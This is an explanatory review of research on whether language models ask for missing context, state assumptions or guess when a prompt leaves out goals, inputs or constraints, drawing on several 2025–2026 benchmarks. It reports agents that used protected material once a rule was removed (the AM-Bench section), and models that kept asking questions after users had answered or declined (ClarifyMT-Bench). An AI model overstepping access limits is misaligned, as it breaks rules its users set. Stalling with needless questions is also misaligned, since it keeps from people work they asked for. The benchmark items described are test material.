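# Whether language models ask for missing context or express uncertainty when a task's constraints are not stated

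## What does it mean for a task to have unstated constraints?

A language model produces text, including computer code, in response to a written request called a prompt. People often leave out of the prompt something the task depends on, such as a library they may not use, a file the model cannot see, or data it must not open. The model can then ask for the missing information, look for it, guess, express uncertainty, or answer as if nothing were missing. Researchers study how models respond in ordinary chat, in programming, and as agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line.

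Suppose a student types "Write a Python function that summarises the sales in sales.csv." A CSV file is a plain-text table with commas between the values. She doesn't mention that her course forbids pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables. She also doesn't include the file or give the names of its columns.

Her request is therefore an underspecified task, meaning that the prompt omits or leaves open information that determines which results are acceptable. The ban on pandas is an unstated constraint, a limit on acceptable results or permitted actions that the user has in mind but does not state in the prompt. If the course runs a script that rejects any submission containing the line `import pandas`, that script is a hidden test, an automatic check of a requirement the model was never given.

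### What a prompt can leave out

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of deliberately incomplete tasks for agents and sorted the information in a task into four kinds: goal, input, context and constraint. They derived these categories from 33 office tasks in a simulated software company by noting which missing information made agents fail or diverge.

The student's prompt leaves out details about the goal, input, context and constraints. The goal is what to produce and what counts as done, and "summarises" could mean a total per month, a total per product or a single number. Input covers where the data are and how to access them, including the column names. Context is background knowledge such as jargon and business rules, for example whether a returned item counts as a negative sale. A constraint is a rule, threshold or method for doing the work, such as the ban on pandas.

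These categories overlap. Pu and colleagues also count implicit requirements and local conventions as context, so a ban that everyone on the course takes for granted could equally go there. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another set of incomplete agent tasks, includes inputs in context and uses "constraint" only for permitted actions, access and approval rules, and things the agent must preserve. A spending limit on a flight search is a constraint in LHAW but would more naturally be part of the goal in AM-Bench. The two benchmarks' results for "missing constraints" therefore cover slightly different things.

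Each kind of information can also fail in two ways. Ambiguity means that the prompt allows several reasonable readings, as "summarises" does. Missing information means that a needed item is absent altogether, like the column names. One AM-Bench task is close to the student's: the agent must total sales by region from rows of transactions. The complete prompt points to the authoritative source. The ambiguous version tells the agent to work out the appropriate context from the available sources, and the version with missing context drops that guidance along with the name of the tool for handing in the report. (Some researchers, Pu and colleagues among them, reserve "underspecification" for missing information. AM-Bench applies it to both, and the wider sense is the more useful one here.)

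Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that the difference between an ambiguous request and a missing fact matters for models. The competing readings of an ambiguous request are there in the wording, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace, so a model can presume a value and answer confidently. This is plausible but not always true. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with vague words such as "the file", agents often went ahead on a confident wrong guess, and the researchers suspect that deleting the detail outright can make the gap easier to notice. For example, one of their deletions turned an instruction about centring into "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is clearly missing something.

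Missing information is not always easy to distinguish from ambiguity. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of underspecified questions, separates expressions that lack a component from expressions with lexical or referential ambiguity, yet by its own definition an expression that lacks a component also has several possible interpretations. A gap seems to be noticeable when the remaining text reads as incomplete.

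### Why a missing rule is different

A task description that leaves out a constraint usually still reads as complete, as in "Write a Python function that summarises the sales in sales.csv."

The resulting work also looks complete. If the model guesses that a column is named `amount` when it is actually named `net_total`, the program stops with an error and the student knows within seconds. If the model imports pandas, the program runs and gives the right totals, so she doesn't learn of the problem until the hidden test rejects her submission.

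AM-Bench measures this by scoring completion of the work separately from compliance with the rules. Huang, Li and colleagues ran 48 tasks on every combination of five models and four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its context and runs its tool calls.

| Condition | Runs that completed the task | Runs that kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt | 77.0% | 98.7% |
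| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents mostly failed to finish when they lacked a goal or context. When they lacked the rules, they finished as often as usual, but none of the completed runs satisfied them.

Both halves of the table need qualification. Agents that stopped to ask received no reply, so some of the unfinished runs reflect a sensible decision to ask. The constraint variants also did more than remove a rule. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete prompt forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, while the version without the rule invites it to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. The 4.7% figure therefore comes from agents whose prompts nudged them in the wrong direction. The completion figure matters more here because it shows that agents kept working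 when the rule was removed.

In LHAW, too, removing a constraint sometimes leaves a different but valid task. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", which becomes "Find me all users". They filter out a case if every trial reaches the same result, that result fails the original standard, and a judge model finds that it completes the task as now written. The student's request could easily be filtered out as well, since a working pandas function does everything she literally asked for. The filter is reasonable for a benchmark about asking, because nothing in such a prompt gives anyone a reason to ask, but it also removes some of the purest cases of an unstated constraint.

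### What a model can do about the gap

The student could get any of six replies.

| Response | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | "Here is your function," above code that imports pandas and reads a column called `amount`. |
| Stated assumption | "I have assumed that you can use pandas and that the sales column is called `amount`." |
| Hedge | "This should work, but you may need to adapt it." |
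| Clarifying question | "What are the columns called, and are there libraries you may not use?" |
| Abstention | "I can't write this without knowing what is in the file." |
| Looking it up | "I opened sales.csv, and the sales column is called `net_total`." |

A stated assumption is much more useful to her than a hedge, because it lets her see at once that pandas is the problem. With only a hedge, she knows that something may be wrong but has to find out what.

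A single reply can also combine these behaviours. A model might write the pandas version, state its assumption and end with a question, and researchers have to decide how to classify that reply. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search the web and write reports, uses three mutually exclusive categories: Unaware, Assume and Ask. "Ask" means that the agent asked a question instead of answering, so the category combines clarifying questions with abstention. "Unaware" covers any answer that does not explicitly recognise the gap, although a model could notice the gap without mentioning it.

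Huang, Li and colleagues define a clarification as an explicit request to the user or controller for task-relevant information or permission. An agent rechecking its own work or a tool's output does not count. The clarification rate is the share of responses or runs with at least one clarifying question. It is a coarse measure because a model that asks the student about her column names and then imports pandas anyway still counts as having clarified.

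A model needs the right tools to look up a missing detail. In a plain chat window it cannot open sales.csv, but an agent with access to the student's folder can read the file's header row. Only the student can supply the ban on pandas, unless the course handbook is also in the folder.

Pu and colleagues build this difference into a score. A model rates each piece of a prompt for criticality (would a wrong value sink the task?) and for guessability (could an agent recover the value if it were gone?), both on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets a guessability of 0.5; an output filename that somebody has to tell it gets 0. The priority for removal is

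priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

On that scale, the column names would score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 for an agent with access to the folder, and the ban on pandas would score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Whether either gap justifies a question also depends on how much the interruption would inconvenience the student.

### Why people leave constraints out

The student is talking the way people normally talk, not being careless. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as broadly cooperative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, and drew from this a maxim about quantity. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Implicature*, the maxim is to be as informative as the exchange requires and to say no more than that. Between two people on the same course, "by the way, no pandas" is more than the exchange requires.

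Experiments roughly support Grice. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* reviews studies in which people retold a story from a video clip, using fewer words and giving less information when the listener had also seen the clip. According to *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge*, speakers adapt to what a listener probably knows, but imperfectly. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* found in two experiments that telling speakers to consider the listener's perspective made no difference, and they still planned their words from what they themselves knew. Those speakers revealed too much, but the same habit could also lead the student to leave out her rule, since she has worked with it for weeks and it takes some effort to remember that the model hasn't been given it.

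Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to prompts in *HearsayBench*, which studies people who ask a model for advice when law, poverty or danger rules out the obvious options. A child in bonded labour may ask how to treat a burn without mentioning the bondage, because to the child it is simply how life is. The paper applies Grice's theory but does not test it, and the listeners in the retelling experiments were people, not models. Shared knowledge is therefore a good explanation for why users omit constraints, but it still lacks direct evidence from prompts. Users may also omit constraints because they lack the time to specify everything or the expertise to know what needs specifying, as Huang, Li and colleagues point out.

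Leaving a requirement out of a prompt often does no harm. For *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), researchers wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, put different subsets of them into prompts, and checked the outputs against both the stated and unstated ones. Models often met the unstated requirements, but not consistently. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse, because the models had trouble following long and complex instructions.

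### How researchers build test cases

To measure how models respond to missing information, researchers need prompts in which they know what is missing. They usually take a complete prompt, remove a piece and keep the original for comparison. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" becomes "What is the weather?", which omits the location the weather tool needs. The researchers made 599 such queries by hand.

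LHAW automates the recipe. A model cuts the prompt into pieces, labels each by kind and rates it, and a second step removes one or two of them. Agents then attempt the altered prompt several times. The gap is "outcome-critical" if they always fail, "divergent" if some runs succeed but the outcomes vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably fill the gap themselves. A second model simulates the user. It has the original prompt, but it answers only questions about the removed pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. For example, if the removed piece was the ban on pandas, the simulated student would not answer a question about returned items.

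All this assumes that whoever sends the short prompt wants exactly what the long prompt described. That hardly matters for the weather query, since the tool needs a location whichever city the user had in mind, but it matters a great deal when a rule is missing. A shop owner who has no course or ban to consider could send the student's exact sentence and be happy with an answer that uses pandas. The sentence has no single correct answer, but the benchmark takes one from a document that the model never saw. A model that picks the most likely reading can therefore serve most users well and still fail the test.

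The choice of what to remove adds further skew. A speaker who follows Grice leaves out what the listener can recover, but LHAW's priority score favours removing the pieces that matter most and that an agent is least able to recover. Real prompts also have such gaps, because people misjudge what a listener knows. The method tests how models handle these serious gaps but doesn't measure how often they occur.

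Iranmanesh and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from situations documented in human rights reports. They wrote 400 messages by hand, each as the affected person might put it, with the constraint left unsaid. People from the regions concerned then read a sample and said who they thought was writing, before seeing the intended answer. They recognised the situation in 189 of 200 messages. The hidden standard is therefore easier to defend as fair, because a knowledgeable reader can infer it from the message alone. But the method only works for constraints that the message hints at. The student's sentence gives no reader a reason to suspect the ban, though a careful reader might have wondered about course rules if she had written "for my assignment".

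## How often do chat models ask when a request is incomplete?

Chat models rarely ask for clarification unless the prompt tells them they can. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models 1,000 factual questions. The models answered nearly all of the ambiguous questions directly, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of them.

### Ambiguous factual questions

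The questions came from AmbigQA, a public dataset that lists every plausible answer to each question. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. Su and Cardie also used 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each worded to have only one meaning.

Each model answered each question and, in a separate task, judged only whether the question was ambiguous. A judge model, GPT-5 nano, then marked whether each reply from the first task contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A reply could get more than one mark. The table shows the results when the models were given only the question.

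| Model | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 75.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.3% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2% | 0.0% | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
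| Claude Sonnet | 2.3% | 0.2% | 54.8% | 30.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.9% | 5.4% | 68.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.9% | 2.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 63.3% |

Seven of the ten models answered at least 96% of the ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered the fewest, at 85.7%, and no model refused more than 1.7%.

Su and Cardie describe the middle of this table as "knowing but not showing". Eight of the ten models correctly labeled 60 to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, yet almost never raised the ambiguity while answering. The last column weakens the evidence for "knowing", because a model that calls most questions ambiguous hasn't necessarily detected anything about a particular one. Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones, so its labels barely distinguish the two. GPT-4o does better, but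 it still flagged most of the clear questions and about 65% of the rewrites, which were worded to have only one reading. Su and Cardie note that many models over-predict ambiguity.

The models rarely asked for clarification, and when they did, it was not reliably on the ambiguous questions. Claude Haiku, which asked most often, did so slightly more on the clear questions than on the ambiguous ones.

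Giving the models Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. On ambiguous questions, Claude Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude Haiku's fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. The passages raised average accuracy on these questions from 46% to 55%, but a model can't learn from an encyclopedia which Annie the user meant. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat relevant text as a sign that the question is answerable.

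These numbers may not fully carry over to ordinary chat, because the answering prompt asked for a direct answer, which may have discouraged questions. The judge's marks are also noisy. For GPT-4.1 on clear questions, it recorded no refusals, no clarifying questions and an answer in 99.5% of replies, but it marked only 93.4% as "only answered". By the judge's own definition, those two percentages should match. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little, but an error of that size doesn't change the conclusion that asking was rare. A wrong guess about Annie wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so many people would rather have a guess than a clarifying question.

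The ten models are also old, all dating from 2025 or earlier and some from much earlier. It's unclear which Claude models were tested, since the main text names Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 while an appendix table lists version 4.5 of both.

### Everyday requests

Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, tested how often five small models asked clarifying questions on 871 everyday prompts that the RIFTS dataset classes as needing clarification or repair. They collected ten replies to each prompt from each model, and GPT-4o checked whether any of the ten contained a clarifying question. Llama-8B asked at least once on 124 of the prompts, the fewest of the five models, and Qwen3-8B on 382, the most.

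That is 14% of prompts against 44%. The two models are about the same size, so size doesn't explain the gap.

Both figures are shares of prompts that drew a clarifying question in at least one of ten replies. The rates per reply would be 1.4% and 4.4% if only one reply to each of those prompts contained a question, and 14% and 44% if all ten contained one. The true rates lie somewhere between, and the low end of that range is about what Su and Cardie found.

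One of the prompts asks for Python code to help the user invest in the Egyptian stock market. Qwen3-8B asked whether the user wanted to fetch data, test a strategy or trade, whether they had access to a financial data source, and whether their broker was local or global. Llama-8B wrote a basic script and added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. Llama-8B's user gets a script immediately, but has to work out what it assumes about data and brokers.

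On another prompt, Llama-8B did better without asking. When a user couldn't "activate my file in jango", the model replied that it assumed they meant Django, a Python framework for building websites, and suggested some likely fixes. In this count, that reply is a failure to ask, although it states an assumption that the user can correct in one line.

The label "ambiguous" is unreliable here too. A model predicted it from the prompt after training on chat logs that another model had annotated. The dataset labels "Is water wet? (short answer only)" as ambiguous, for example. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the prompts into the same two classes, its labels matched the dataset's only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the 871 prompts probably needed no question. The comparison between models still holds, because they all received the same prompts.

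### When the prompt offers a choice

Models ask for clarification much more often when the prompt mentions asking. Su and Cardie cite work from 2023 that found ChatGPT often failed to ask for clarification unless prompted to. CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether models could detect an ambiguity and write a question about it, but only in a single turn. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to conversations in which the user may be unhelpful.

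The study used 1,020 ambiguous requests, 85 for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity, most of them written by language models and then checked by people. Each request became six conversations of two or three turns, one for each type of simulated user, making 6,120 in total. One type of user gives exactly the missing detail and another declines to say more. The others are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves or state something false. At each turn the model had to ask or answer, and its instructions were to ask if the request was missing something essential. Every opening request is ambiguous, so a model's accuracy on the first turn is also the rate at which it asked for clarification on that turn.

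| Model | Asked about the opening request | Answered after the user gave the detail | Asked again after a vague reply | Answered after the user declined to say more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.4% | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| o3 | 71.8% | 55.9% | 73.3% | 56.5% |
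| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 48.3% | 75.6% | 44.4% |

GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question on 77.7% of these requests, compared with 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. Qwen2.5-7B asked on 87.4% and 0.3%, respectively. Part of the gap must come from the requests themselves, since "Help me write a report" gives a model far more reason to ask than "Who played Annie?" does. But GPT-4.1 still asked 62.4% of the time when a request had an unclear person or thing, the kind closest to AmbigQA, so a low default rate doesn't mean that a model can't ask.

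The tendency to answer too early seems to vary by model in Luo and colleagues' results, although they conclude that models are biased towards it. Qwen2.5-7B fits their conclusion, because it usually answered after one vague reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem. When a simulated user said something like "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine," it asked another question more than 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again in most conversations where the user had just supplied the missing detail.

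They also report that accuracy falls sharply from the first turn to the second, for example from 71.8% to 46.1% for o3. This may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Elsewhere they give o3's accuracy on the second turn alone as 64.2%, and 71.8% × 64.2% is 46.1%. The same multiplication comes within a point of the reported figure for all ten models. The second-turn scores therefore seem to count a conversation as correct only if the model handled both turns correctly, and such a score falls even if the model is equally accurate on each turn.

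How often models asked a question on the first turn depended heavily on the kind of gap in the request. Nearly every model asked about "Help me write a report" and about "You remember the new update, right?" When the scope was unclear, as in "Tell me about quantum computing", Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 27.1% of the time, o3 28.2% and DeepSeek-V3 16.5%. This fits the idea that a gap is easy to notice when the text reads as incomplete. The benchmark is also strict, because a short overview of quantum computing is a good reply to that request.

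### Asking enough questions

One question often isn't enough. The student who wants her sales summarised has left out both the column names and the ban on pandas. If the model asks only about the columns, it will still write a function that fails.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, by Huang and colleagues, tests this with 9,006 tasks made from 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Each problem has a known number of missing facts, *k*, which is the size of the smallest set of facts that always settles the answer. The exception is general knowledge, where the models make up their own questions.

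Suppose a model has to identify an animal and is told only that it can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers will always identify it, so *k* is 3. If the animal is the shark, the answer about gills is enough, but there is no way to tell that in advance.

This design addresses a problem with many tests of asking, where a model can seem good at asking because it guesses well. On an older medical benchmark called MediQ, a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60 to 70% of cases right from the incomplete description alone. Huang and colleagues therefore pair the same incomplete problem with different hidden answers, so that a model can't succeed just by guessing the most likely one. They also score whether the model collected enough facts to settle the answer, separately from whether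 it got the answer right. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a simpler design in which the conversation ends as soon as the model answers, and a scorer checks the answer against everything the user wanted.

The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the logic problems, they mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only 0.6% of cases. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to name the missing facts, no model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% of the time when three were. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little.

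For most models, a poor first question made little difference to whether they got enough information. Huang and colleagues compared logic problems where the first question was useful with problems where the first was not but the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of attempts that ended with enough information differed by less than five percentage points. When more facts were missing, the models that did well were those that kept asking questions.

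The order of questions mattered more in medicine, where the right next question depends on the last answer. In an example on the project page by Huang and colleagues, a patient has arm pain, and the model asks where it is worst. The patient says the hand, so the model asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold and then whether a finger clicks when it bends, which leads to a diagnosis of trigger finger. If the pain had been in the forearm, the next question would have been about redness of the skin. Models that asked the right questions in the wrong order made more mistakes, even when they eventually had every fact they needed.

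These rates don't show how often models ask by default, because the models had been told they could ask and something was always there to answer them. For a chat model, asking the student a question is only the first step.

### Newer models, and what users leave out

Newer models still seem to depend heavily on what the user volunteers. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested three OpenAI GPT-6 models (Sol, Luna and Astra) on health conversations with simulated patients. They scored 9 to 12 points lower with a reserved patient in a hurry than with one who supplied more information. In one case, Astra answered yes and advised contacting a child's paediatrician or pharmacist that day to confirm the treatment plan, but several details of the child's history and exposures never came up.

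It's hard to say how much of that is the model's fault. The private patient asks for a focused conversation, and the models followed that request. A doctor in the same position would probably still ask one or two pointed questions. But a patient who shares more would also help a model that asks good questions, so the difference in scores is only indirect evidence of how well the models ask.

Models show a similar reluctance to ask questions when giving legal advice, and limited skill at asking them. *LexPilot* (2026), a test built on consultations in Chinese civil cases, found that under the original prompt models could skip clarification and go straight to predicting a verdict. Even after the prompt was rewritten to require a question, Claude Opus 5, the best model on this task, failed within two attempts to produce a relevant question that the facts of the case could answer in 25.83% of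 consultations.

The closest evidence for how often a 2026 model asks by default comes from research agents. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller specialised agents, with no hint in their instructions that a query might be incomplete. All three most often answered without acknowledging that anything was missing. When they did acknowledge a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

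For that study, three junior researchers used one of the agents in their own work for two weeks. The study examined 203 cases in which someone rephrased a query after reading the answer, and in 176 of them the final version contained information missing from the first. Users had most often left out the scope of the question, such as a period, place or population (45% of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). Three people are a small sample, and the count covers only conversations where someone was unhappy enough with the answer to try again, so it can't show how often first queries are incomplete.

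It does show that these users supplied the missing detail only after seeing an answer. Some may not have known until then that it mattered. There is also little in the answer itself to indicate that a detail is missing. When the same study removed such details from benchmark queries, the reports covered less of what the original query asked for, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before.

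Models seem especially bad at asking about scope when users leave it out. Missing scope drew some of the lowest asking rates in *ClarifyMT-Bench*. In Su and Cardie's data, models explaining why a question was ambiguous cited scope much less often than people did, and cited two things sharing a name more often. The three studies define scope somewhat differently, so their categories match only loosely. But a rule like the student's ban on pandas resembles a missing scope more than a confusing name, since the request makes sense without it.

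## Do models notice that something is missing?

A model has to notice that the student's request leaves something out, identify what is missing, and then ask her about pandas. It can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy for a living room 6 metres long, but doesn't mention the room's width. OpenAI's o3-mini asked for the width. DeepSeek R1 wrote that the missing width made the problem ambiguous, then answered 10, which is enough for a single row. Claude 3.7 also answered 10, without mentioning the width. A clarification rate counts both answers as the same failure because neither model asked for the width, even though R1 noticed it was missing and Claude gave no sign of noticing.

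### Incomplete mathematics problems

Huang, Qin and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They created 1,311 incomplete problems by taking problems from two mathematics collections and removing either one fact or the question itself. In one original problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel a hallway, so the hallway is 10 metres long. The incomplete version omits the 90 seconds but still asks for the length.

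Each model received every problem twice, once alone and once with an instruction to ask for information if it needed any. The table shows results averaged over the five models and both collections.

| Problem | Asked when given the problem alone | Asked when told to ask if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One fact missing | 26% | 50% |
| Question missing | 16% | 49% |
| Complete | 2% | 4% |

The models almost never asked about complete problems. Their questions are therefore better evidence that they noticed something missing than the ambiguity judgements in Su and Cardie's test, where models also called many clear questions ambiguous. But even when allowed to ask, the models answered about half of the incomplete problems instead of asking.

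Models asked for missing information least often when the question itself was missing, which is surprising because such a text is plainly incomplete. Perhaps they have seen so many mathematics problems that they supply a likely question themselves.

DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Plus show their reasoning, so the researchers had a judge model read it in the cases where the two models failed to ask. The reasoning showed three patterns.

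Sometimes a model's reasoning mentioned the gap but its answer did not address it. In one case, R1's reasoning included a decision to request more details and a draft question, but the reply gave a final answer instead. In 19 to 28% of failures on problems with a missing fact, the reasoning mentioned a need to ask. This may be an undercount, because the judge read only the first ten steps of long reasoning.

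More often, the models used their reasoning to try to fill in the missing information. One problem asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, without giving n. R1 tried n = 0, which leaves a remainder of 6, and n = 1, which leaves 0. It wrote that no single answer was possible without more information about n, then looked for a pattern that might work for every n. About three quarters of the failures on problems with a missing fact included attempts like this. Across the five models, reasoning that ended without a question was 1.1 to 2.6 times as long on these problems as on complete ones.

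When the question was missing, the models usually invented one. One prompt consisted only of the sentence "The problem must be solved without the use of a calculator." R1 made up a triangle with corners at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (6, 3), treated its area as the user's question, and correctly calculated 17/2. The models invented a goal in more than 90% of these failures, and their reasoning mentioned a need to ask in only 1 to 5%.

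Huang, Qin and colleagues suspect that models notice incomplete problems but lack the ability to ask. As evidence, they found that 85 to 100% of the questions models asked addressed the missing item. But this figure only covers problems where a model asked a question, and those probably had more obvious gaps. When models invented a goal, their reasoning almost never mentioned that anything was missing, which also fits the theory badly.

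### Picking the right question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests more directly whether models can identify what is missing. A problem consists of variables, constraints that relate them, some known values, and a target variable to solve for. It is underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. In most QuestBench problems, one more value is enough to determine it, and the model must choose from a list the question that would obtain that value.

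Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. With x₀ for the eggs she started with, x₁ for the eggs she ate and y for the eggs left, the problem is

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1.

The model can ask for x₀, ask for x₁, or say that it doesn't need to ask anything. Asking for x₁ is useless because the prompt already gives it. Asking for x₀ lets the model solve the problem. For example, if Janet started with 12 eggs, she has 11 left.

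The logic problems work the same way. Each gives rules about a person called Alice, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, she is stubborn", and the model must find the one unknown trait that settles a question about her. The planning problems describe a partly known arrangement of blocks, and the model must ask about the position that determines the shortest way to rearrange them. On average, a school mathematics problem has 3.5 variables, a logic problem has 38 and a planning problem has 46.

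| Solver | School maths in words | School maths as equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 98.0% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 96.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 96.7% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 94.7% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| Simple search program, ten steps deep | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93.9% |

To check whether the scores were low simply because the problems are hard to solve, Li, Kim and Wang looked only at problems where the model had solved at least one complete version. In logic, accuracy at choosing the right question hardly changed, and they conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to tell what is missing from it. The logic result is weak evidence, because the answers are true or false and a model can often guess correctly. Even Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, solved at least one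 complete version of 1,101 of the 1,150 problems. The planning result is more convincing, since a model is unlikely to guess a working plan. Accuracy in planning rose for nearly every model, but the best model still chose the right question only 54% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether models noticed that a problem was incomplete. They mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to solve the complete ones and answer "not sure" to the rest. About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o answered "not sure" to 0.7% of all the planning problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%.

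On the equations, Gemini was much better at identifying what was missing than at noticing that something was missing. It chose the right question from a list 96.7% of the time. When it had to detect the incomplete problems itself, it scored 22 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms, while random labelling scored 43. The list makes the task easier because it hints that something may be missing, and a chat user's prompt contains no such hint. Across all models, the two skills were only weakly correlated, at 0.09 to 0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

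These experiments ended in March 2025, and no QuestBench scores appear to have been published for 2026 models. The planning scores are probably out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 difficult planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. But those tasks had complete descriptions, so they didn't test whether newer models can find a missing fact.

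### Constraints that common sense supplies

A careful reader can work out some unstated constraints without asking. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that answers "drive" may just favour driving, without having thought about the car. They therefore pair each question with a near-identical one where the constraint doesn't apply. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

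Their main benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs, which human raters checked. The two versions usually differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp" in a question about carrying something. If p₁ is how often a model chooses the option that the constraint requires when it applies, and p₀ is how often it chooses that option when the constraint doesn't apply, then

selectivity = p₁ − p₀.

A model that always answers "drive" has p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1, so its selectivity is 0. The table shows five of the ten models.

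| Model | Constraint applies (p₁) | Constraint removed (p₀) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it acted on constraints that weren't there in 18% of its replies. All ten models acted on absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. A test that only includes questions with a hidden constraint would therefore overrate all of them. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

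The models still do poorly on questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. 73% of their replies to these questions were correct, compared with 92 to 100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. They measured how strongly each model favoured walking to the car wash, and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that accounted for the need to bring the car would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. The preference for walking was weaker for the car wash than for the coffee shop at every distance, but it faded in much the same way for both as distance increased. The need for the car had some influence,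 but in six of the seven models a short distance outweighed it. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

Noticing a constraint can therefore be a matter of degree. It also seems hard to improve by prompting. The researchers tried three prompts on four models. One prompt told the model to think step by step, and another told it to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model gave a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 no better at spotting real constraints and slightly more likely to act on constraints that weren't there.

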